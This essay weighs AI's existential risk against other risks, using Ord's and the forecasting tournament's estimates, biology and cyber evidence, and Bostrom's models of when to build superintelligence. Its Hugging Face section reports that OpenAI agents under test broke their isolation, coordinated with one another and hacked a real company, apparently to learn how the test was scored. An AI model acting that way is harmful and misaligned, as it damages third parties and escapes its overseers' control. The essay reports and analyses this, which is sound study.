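Ord explained some of his reasoning in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. His 10% for AI is the product of a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He put the risk from engineered pandemics (1 in 30) far above that from natural ones (1 in 10,000) mostly because evolution doesn't favour viruses that kill all their hosts, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might be trying to make one. He attributed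 little of the engineered-pandemic risk to well-meaning experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because the results are still fairly close to the wild types.

In the caption to his table, Ord wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That would put the risk from engineered pandemics between 1% and 10%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a largely admiring forum post, finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject, and Pamlin and Armstrong's figure lies far outside it. Ord's total is close to the 2008 median, but this is only weak evidence that either is accurate, because Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers and talked to one another.

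Four years later, in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed what had changed. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were following a lower path than the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nuclear risk had risen in his view, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms-control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026 with no possibility of renewal, and the largest private funder of work on nuclear peace had left the field. On pandemics, he saw faster vaccines and better detection, but also weak government spending and easier access to biotechnology. He called the overall picture for pandemics and AI mixed. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones so coarsely that none had clearly changed.

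### The Persuasion Tournament

One person's guesses may reflect that person's outlook. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set out to collect forecasts from people who disagreed, and to have them argue. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it ran from June to October 2022 and included 80 specialists in the relevant risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

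Forecasters cannot be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers gave participants an incentive to persuade one another and also scored how well they predicted other participants' answers. There is some support for the second method, because people who do well at it also tend to be accurate about the near future, but nobody knows whether they are accurate about the year 2100.

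The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chances at 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

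Some of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, a partly machine-written page, reports that superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. A companion page, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, reports that superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI developments that occurred, while experts had assigned 24.6%.

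Both groups were therefore too cautious in their forecasts about AI, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk, but a weaker reason to discount their estimates for viruses or nuclear war. Averaging over only the events that happened also favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything. The experts' record is also flawed, because the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The organisers thought this looked like a search for confirming evidence over a period too distant for any result to embarrass anyone.

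titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't use such forecasts for AI at all. If that is right, forecasts of extinction by engineered virus are probably no better, since nobody has a track record on those either. But anyone who argues for building AI or for waiting, based on how dangerous the world would be without it, still needs some estimate of that danger, even if they refuse to write down a number.

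### Taking AI out of the totals

Ord's total is 1 in 6 and his figure for AI is 1 in 10. Simple subtraction leaves 6.7%. It is slightly more accurate to divide the chances of survival, because humanity has to survive AI and everything else:

$$1-\frac{5/6}{9/10}\approx 7.4\%.$$

A third method combines only the non-AI rows of his table, treating them as independent, which gives 8.7%. The discrepancy comes from rounding, since all the rows, including AI, combine to about 1 in 5.6, while Ord gives the total as 1 in 6. His guesses imply a non-AI risk of roughly 7% to 9% over the century.

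The same calculation works for the tournament medians. The last column below spreads each remainder evenly over the years it covers, about 77 for the tournament.

| Source | Total | AI | Remainder | Remainder per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 16.7% | 10% | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.6% | 0.008% |

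Ord's yearly figure is nearly ten times the superforecasters'. If these rates stayed constant, humanity would have even odds of lasting about 900 years on Ord's figure and about 8,600 on the superforecasters'. Both periods are much longer than a ten-year pause, but they imply very different prospects under a permanent ban. Even the superforecasters' rate, about 1 in 12,000 a year, is seven times the upper bound on natural risk of 1 in 87,000, so on this evidence most of the danger in a world without AI would be human-made.

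Part of the gap arises because Ord's figures cover every kind of existential catastrophe, while the tournament figures in the table cover only extinction, though it is unclear how much this explains. Subtracting AI risk from total risk is also rougher for the tournament than for Ord, because the two medians may come from different forecasters and the difference between them may not match any participant's opinion.

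### How much depends on engineered pandemics

In Ord's table, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage total 0.3 percentage points. Engineered pandemics contribute 3.3 points, a little under two-fifths of the non-AI risk. Fodor (2020), a critic of Ord's book, notes that most of what remains after AI and engineered pandemics is "unforeseen" and "other" risk. The "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

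An allowance for unforeseen risks is reasonable, since many of today's dangers were unimagined a century ago, but it is almost impossible to test. Outside the two catch-all categories, engineered pandemics make up about nine-tenths of the remaining risk, and researchers can at least gather evidence about them. People who argue that the world would be dangerous without AI usually cite engineered pandemics when they want a specific danger large enough to compare with AI.

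Unfortunately it is also one of the figures on which estimates differ most. The estimates in Aird's database run from Ord's 3.3% down to Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.0001%, a ratio of more than 30,000. Fodor put the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002% over a century, though he asked readers not to take the number very seriously and offered it mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in a 2017 paper, gave a yearly figure for biological warfare and terrorism that works out at about 0.02% a century. (Snyder-Beattie is the same researcher who bounded natural extinction with Ord.)

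If the 0.02% replaces Ord's own figure and the rest of his table stays the same, the non-AI risk, excluding the catch-all categories, falls from about 3.6% to about 0.3%. That is about a thirtieth of the risk from AI, rather than about a third. Changing this one row is therefore enough to make AI's help against other risks look like a minor consideration rather than a major one.

The superforecasters were much closer to the low end than Ord. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 0.8%, less than a quarter of Ord's figure for an engineered pandemic that permanently ends humanity's prospects. The main tournament didn't ask about extinction from pathogens, because its funders worried that the discussion might spread dangerous information. But extinction is much harder to cause than the death of a tenth of humanity.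 *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Ord's argument from intent explains why the history of natural disease is a poor guide here, but it doesn't show how likely a group is to have both the skill to make such a pathogen and the wish to use it. There is also a statistical reason for caution, because when people rank dangers by very uncertain guesses, those at the top tend to be ones they overestimated. Engineered pandemics are at or near the top of most non-AI lists. But AI is usually at the top of the whole list, so correcting for this might lower the estimates of both AI and non-AI risk.

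### A table without AI and a world without AI

All these estimates of the remaining risk come from forecasts for a world in which AI might well arrive. Ord thought there was an even chance that AI more intelligent than humanity would arrive this century, so his 3.3% for engineered pandemics is an average over futures with and without such AI. To work out the risk in futures without it, one has to know how such AI would change the risk from engineered pandemics.

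If, for illustration, futures with and without advanced AI are given equal weight and AI doubles the risk of an engineered pandemic, the average of 3.3% implies a risk of 2.2% without AI and 4.4% with it. If AI halves the risk, the two figures are reversed. Ord's table is compatible with both cases, so it doesn't show whether AI would raise or lower the risk. If AI is responsible for some of the 3.3%, it would be circular to treat the whole figure as a risk that AI is needed to reduce.

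The causes are also not independent. Ord estimated only a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war would by itself cause an existential catastrophe, yet in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues he judged that wars between great powers effectively add more than a percentage point to the total risk. War makes governments more willing, for instance, to build biological weapons and take risks with new technology. A treaty that ended the race to build AI might ease the rivalry between great powers and so lower several of the risks in the table, though a ban that one power imposed on another might worsen the rivalry and raise those risks.

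*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction between background and transition risks to Ord's figures. The background risks are natural hazards, nuclear war and climate change, all of which are tiny in Ord's table. The paper treats most of the non-AI danger as a series of further transition risks, each tied to the arrival of a new technology such as synthetic biology, and puts these at about 8% for the century. If so, the table of remainders is misleading because it spreads the risk evenly over the years. The danger would be low until the technology matured and then jump, and a society that banned AI and also slowed the riskiest biology could postpone much of it.

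The figures apply even less well to a freeze at the level of late 2026. Ord published his in 2020, and the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release. None of the forecasters had seen the models that would stay in use under a freeze, so their estimates of biological risk include at most a guess about what those models would add.

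## Evidence on whether AI raises or lowers other dangers

AI could make pandemics and wars less likely and still leave the world more dangerous, if it added more risk than it removed. Let $h_i$ be the chance that danger $i$ causes a catastrophe this century in a world without advanced AI, $m_i$ the factor by which AI multiplies that chance, and $a$ the danger that AI brings of its own. As long as the chances are small enough to add together, AI makes the century safer only if

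$$\sum_i h_i(1-m_i)>a.$$

On existing estimates, AI would have to remove most other risk to offset the risk it adds. On Ord's figures, an AI that removed every other danger would lower total risk this century by 7 to 9 percentage points, which is less than the 10% he attributes to AI itself. On the median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI would have to remove nearly all other extinction risk to offset its own using the experts' figures, and about three-fifths of it using the superforecasters'. The balance looks better if the protection lasts into later centuries, since humanity goes through the transition to advanced AI only once.

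Researchers can't measure $m_i$ directly for a catastrophe that has never happened, but they can measure parts of it, such as whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work or how quickly programmers fix the flaws AI finds.

### Novices in the laboratory

The usual worry about AI and pandemics is that it could teach dangerous skills to people who have the motive but not the training. It could also help trained scientists in a weapons programme. But it could lower the risk by helping researchers design vaccines, or by helping health agencies recognise an outbreak while it is still small.

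Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the first worry with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

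Those percentages represent four and five people, too few to show whether the tool is useless or fairly useful. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the five tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help. AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

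The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, an error that the researchers think newer specialised systems make much less often. People may also learn to use AI better, since two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could manage the whole project alone. As of October 2026, no comparable trial of that year's models seems to have appeared.

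The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has found a much larger effect on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The two results are compatible, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying it out. But AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, so manual skill may be a lower barrier than the trial suggests.

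How much such help matters depends on the size of the underlying risk, which is disputed. Suppose AI made it 40% more likely that an engineered pandemic would end humanity's prospects, a figure borrowed from the trial's central estimate for a single task. That would add 1.3 percentage points to Ord's estimate of 3.3% per century, but less than 0.01 points to the 0.02% implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure.

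### Vaccines and early warning

AI has already produced results in protective biology, but they are several steps away from stopping an outbreak. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) mentions AlphaFold and similar systems, which learned from public data to design proteins better than the best human scientists. Hong and colleagues also point to demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work, and suggest that experts benefit more than novices because experts can tell when an answer is wrong. If so, AI may help vaccine developers sooner than it helps amateurs, though it would also help the experts in a state weapons programme.

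Designing a vaccine is often the quickest part of developing it. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacture took most of the intervening time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little. AI could save much more time by shortening trials or making factories easier to convert, but this is still unproven.

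The same is true of early warning. AI could search genetic data from hospital or sewage samples for unfamiliar pathogens, but people have to collect the samples and act on the alarm. A useful measure would be how many days earlier health authorities respond, which a high score on stored data doesn't show.

### Attack and defence in software

For cyberattacks, there is much better evidence both that AI raises the danger and that it lowers it. Finding a flaw in a program can help an attacker break in or let the owner fix it.

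AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, rating tasks by how long they would take a human expert. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models had beaten that trend by May. Models had also completed simulated attacks on whole networks, but the networks were small and undefended, and the models already had access to them.

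In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder simulation, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost \$168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

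AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team defended the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some real British company networks unaided. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not show how much the AI contributed.

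On the defending side, Anthropic has given selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos models since April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so that they can search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July.

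Repair is much slower. Anthropic itself wrote in May that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify and patch the flaws, and that some volunteer maintainers of open-source software had asked it to slow down. Later counts appear in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). They disagree widely:

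| Count | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May: serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Punto Informatico: flaws found by partners and Anthropic together | over 135,000 | over 9,300 | 7% |
| VulnCheck, November: all findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| EconoTimes, November: flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

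VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reports the lowest share of flaws fixed, partly because it counts every finding, including the four-fifths that Anthropic had not made public. Some fixes also go unrecorded. But by every count, most of the flaws were still unfixed.

Many of the software flaws Claude has found may matter less than the totals suggest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about the first months, though the count includes only attacks that somebody noticed.

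Defence depends largely on whether people can make repairs before attackers get equally good tools. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, citing AISI, said that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a study in which half the flaws in third-party components were still open after 358 days. If repair proceeds at a constant rate, 70% to 79% of such flaws will remain open when downloadable models match today's best. AI may speed up repair as well. The head of HackerOne, a security company, writes in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings* that its customers now fix a critical flaw in half the time, but that their backlog of critical flaws has grown nearly 29-fold.

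### The Hugging Face incident

In these examples, AI helps people attack or defend, but in July 2026, AI agents carried out an attack that no person had ordered. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

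OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI later paused part of its training. In August, AISI reported a similar problem, in which agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

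The incident is direct evidence that $a$ is above zero for harm in general, because the harm came from the AI's own pursuit of a goal. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were in a test that called for hacking and people eventually contained them. A single incident also doesn't give a rate, which would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without trouble. The week's delay in tracing the attack is still worrying, since people can't stop an agent until they know it is theirs.

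### War and political freedom

The evidence on how AI affects the risk of war consists mostly of plausible mechanisms. AI could make a surprise attack more tempting, or push governments to hand decisions to machines because people are too slow. Nielsen notes that the Soviet Union had already moved toward this with Dead Hand, a system designed to retaliate automatically if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. AI could also lower the risk by warning that a crisis is building, checking compliance with treaties or finding terms both sides can accept.

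Forecasting is the easiest of these benefits to test, because researchers can score an AI's predictions on questions that resolve within months. A good score would show that the forecasts are accurate, but not that governments would act on them, since governments often ignore good warnings. Researchers can also test an AI mediator in negotiation exercises and count the agreements. Great-power wars are too rare to test whether either tool makes them less frequent, so that benefit remains a hope even if both tools work well.

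A dictatorship needs informers, censors and police, and it can fall when enough of them refuse to cooperate. AI that did their work would remove this protection for political freedom. Citizens could also use AI, for example to translate banned reporting or find contradictions in official statistics, but these uses seem unlikely to make up for the loss of police who might disobey. This is only a judgement about mechanisms, and different laws could change the balance.

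### Does aligned AI still spread dangerous capability?

Alignment research tries to make AI do what its developers or users intend. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that even complete success wouldn't make superintelligence safe, because the main danger is the power it gives to whoever controls it. A deep understanding of nature can serve both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and semiconductors, but also to nuclear weapons. If Bostrom's urn holds a black ball that is cheap to make (Nielsen calls it a "recipe for ruin"), superintelligence might find it within years, while people alone would have taken centuries or never found it.

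An aligned model could refuse to help with such a recipe. Nielsen doesn't expect refusals to hold for long, because armed forces and some open-source developers will want models without them, and people can cheaply retrain a downloaded model to remove them. He also thinks that alignment work hastens the problem. Training on human ratings of a model's answers began as safety research, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, which helped start the current AI race.

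The argument depends on a cheap recipe existing and on some people being willing to use it. Nielsen agrees that nobody knows of such a recipe. His example of willing people is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that mid-2025 models would probably not have helped such a group's least skilled members much, but Nielsen is writing about much more capable systems.

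One reply is that people can build the defences first. Governments could control the equipment for making DNA, require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and use AI to help. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response and expects it to work in the short term. He supports such efforts, including differential technological development and d/acc (a programme to speed up defensive technology), but he doesn't see a complete route to success. Defence may be harder than attack, and a sudden jump in capability could leave institutions no time to adapt.

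Project Glasswing tested this reply on a small scale by giving defenders a powerful model before the public could use one. It shows that a head start helps defenders find problems, but that they can lose the head start if people are slow to fix what they find. Defense may be easier in biology in one respect. Screening DNA orders or cleaning indoor air protects against many pathogens at once, including unknown ones, so defenders don't have to fix each weakness separately.

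Neither of those measures needs superintelligence, so the reply can support delaying advanced AI as easily as building it. The case for building AI sooner depends on whatever defences only advanced AI could provide, and its supporters have not yet shown that these would outweigh the new dangers.

### How far trials and incident reports reach

A randomised trial measures how particular models affect particular people's performance on a particular task. Estimating the risk of an attack also requires knowing such things as how many people would try, how many of them the police would catch, and how well vaccines would contain an outbreak. AI could affect all of these, and a trial of novices alone cannot measure the combined result. AISI's simulations have had the same limitation, though in May the institute said it planned to add active defences to them.

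Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for, as the Hugging Face attack did. But they do not show what would have happened without AI. They also omit some attacks. A victim may report a break-in, but an attack that failed because somebody had repaired a flaw may leave no record, which makes AI look more harmful than it is. Break-ins that victims never notice or keep secret make it look less harmful, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

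Even a perfect record of incidents would reveal little about the risk of the rarest and worst outcomes. Ord's estimate of 3.3% per century for engineered pandemics is about 1 chance in 3,000 a year. The chance of getting through a decade without such a catastrophe would be 99.3% if AI doubled that risk and 99.8% if AI halved it. Because these chances are so close, a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence either way. Estimating AI's net effect on this kind of risk therefore requires a model of how smaller, measurable changes add up.

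## Models of when, if ever, to build superintelligence

Formal models can help people decide how long to wait before building superintelligence if they already accept an estimate of how dangerous it would be. The models can't provide that estimate, because it is one of their inputs. Their results range from no delay to many decades, mainly because some models count every death during a delay as a harm, while others count only the end of humanity.

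### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A roulette player can stay safe by putting down the gun, but without superintelligence people would keep dying, as about 170,000 do every day now. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without an operation brings a small chance of death, and the chances add up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Superintelligence might likewise give everyone longer, healthier lives by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

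The patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Whether that is wise depends on how fast the disease is advancing and how fast surgery is improving. Most of the paper analyzes the equivalent tradeoff for AI.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts the person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people now alive. He leaves the impersonal view for later work. He warns in a note at the start of the online version that choosing the best date all things considered would also require weighing other important factors.

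### Build now or never

The first model offers only two choices. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If somebody builds it now and it works, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure $x$, building now lengthens the average life if

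$$(1-x)\cdot 1400>40,$$

or in other words if $x$ is below about 97%.

The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length. At a constant yearly death rate $m$, a person can expect to live another $1/m$ years. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the value of a year of life before and after. Building now is then better than never building if

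$$x<1-\frac{q_0m_1}{q_1m_0}.$$

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. The assumption about longevity matters much more. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

A 97% threshold means only that building superintelligence now would be better than never building it, as long as the risk is below 97%. It doesn't mean that people should accept a risk that high, because they would usually do better to wait while researchers reduce it.

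### How long to wait

The second model adds that option. Bostrom assumes that the risk of a fatal launch starts at $p_0$ and falls by a constant proportion each year, so that after $t$ years it is $P(t)=p_0e^{-rt}$. The expected remaining life of a person alive today is then

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. $E(t)$ is highest when the risk has fallen to

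$$P=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3%, but that takes under four years from a starting risk of 50%.

Very slow safety progress also shortens the optimal wait, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly. With progress of 1% a year and an initial risk of 50%, the model's best option is to launch immediately. If safety never improved, an immediate launch would be best at any risk below the 97% threshold, even 95%, and never launching would be best above it.

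The constant death rate makes short delays look deadlier than they are. A life expectancy of 40 years gives a rate of 2.5% a year, at which 22% of people now alive would die within a decade. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of a world population of roughly eight billion. Most people will die near the end of their 40 years rather than at an even rate throughout. If safety improves by 10% a year, replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in the same formula lowers the risk at which to launch from 19% to 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. This correction is rough, and it exaggerates a little because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the paper's shortest delays depend heavily on the constant 2.5% rate.

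### Discounting, better lives and fear of loss

People may care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which favours waiting because it reduces the value of the centuries that success would bring. If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner, because each year of delay is a year of the better life lost.

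He also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so the last version of the model values each extra year somewhat less than the one before. He bases the size of this reduction on studies in health economics. The table shows the best delay for three combinations of starting risk and safety progress, with each row adding to the assumptions in the row above.

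| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these adjustments shift the best date without overturning the basic result. This fits the middle column, but in the last column the best delay rises from zero to 29 years and falls back to zero, even though the danger and the rate of safety progress stay the same. So when progress is slow, the timing depends as much on how people value distant years as on anything about AI.

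In the risk-averse version of the model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting until the best launch date still leaves a 21% chance that everyone dies.

### Reaching the capability fast, then pausing

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom then divides the wait into two stages. The first lasts until developers have a system they could deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely.

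He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second stage, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, a total drop of nearly half. The annual rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that.

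The best pause is usually short because most of the gains come early. Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause is about nine months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

Bostrom also asks what would be best if people could shorten the first stage, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario, if the risk is 20% or 50%, they should get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. At 80%, they shouldn't hurry at all.

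The case for hurrying depends on a burst of safety progress once the real system exists, and the model assumes the size and length of that burst. If progress were no faster with the system than before, getting it early would not add any safety. The model also leaves out any danger from the system before deployment, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If a much more capable system could escape while researchers were studying it, a rapid first stage would also bring that danger forward. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks the basic trade-offs would still apply in a more gradual process.

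One extension replaces the fixed pause with a rule that sets its length according to safety test results. Nobody knows at the start of the pause how dangerous the system is, but each test it passes allows an earlier launch and each test it fails delays the launch. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. The rule does better than a fixed date in both scenarios, but only if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

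The best time to build superintelligence also depends on how ordinary death rates change in the meantime. If near-superintelligent AI helped somebody make bioweapons or start a war, waiting would become more dangerous. An effective treatment for ageing would make it less dangerous. Bostrom estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, waiting 50 years would harm people no more than waiting ten years does now. Someone who wants a long moratorium for the sake of safety therefore has good reason to support research on ageing.

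### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody controls when superintelligence is built and trying to change the date has other effects. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

A pause in AI development could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift AI into military programmes with less public oversight. If companies kept improving chips and algorithms while they stopped training larger models, capability could jump abruptly when the pause ended.

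A short pause could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that if the people who set the launch date are always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, each new group may postpone it again. Strict enforcement of the pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, while weak enforcement would reward cheating.

How likely these failures are depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom most favours a pause by a leading developer that uses its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but carries a greater risk of militarisation or of staying in place too long. A worldwide ban with inspections could reduce the military risk, but development could not continue anywhere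 if the ban remained after it was no longer needed. He also describes a more limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

These warnings count against badly designed pauses, but they don't show that pausing is worse than carrying on, because Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the harms are. His advice to hurry through the first stage could also make the brief pause at the end harder to achieve. A race to reach the capability could leave no developer far enough ahead to pause alone, and the pause would then require an agreement between rivals who had just been racing.

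### Counting humanity instead of people

For the impersonal side of the question, Bostrom cites a simple model that Binder published in 2021. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives to realise its potential. If $h$ is the background hazard rate and $P(t)$ the risk of a fatal launch after a delay of $t$ years, that chance is

$$e^{-ht}\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr).$$

The first factor is the probability that nothing else destroys humanity during the delay, and the second is the probability that the launch succeeds. Each extra year lowers the first and, if safety is improving, raises the second. Waiting therefore helps as long as $P$ falls faster than

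$$h(1-P)$$

per year. The corresponding rate in Bostrom's model with no discounting is

$$m_0(1-P)-m_1,$$

where the small subtraction of $m_1$ allows for the life people enjoy while they wait.

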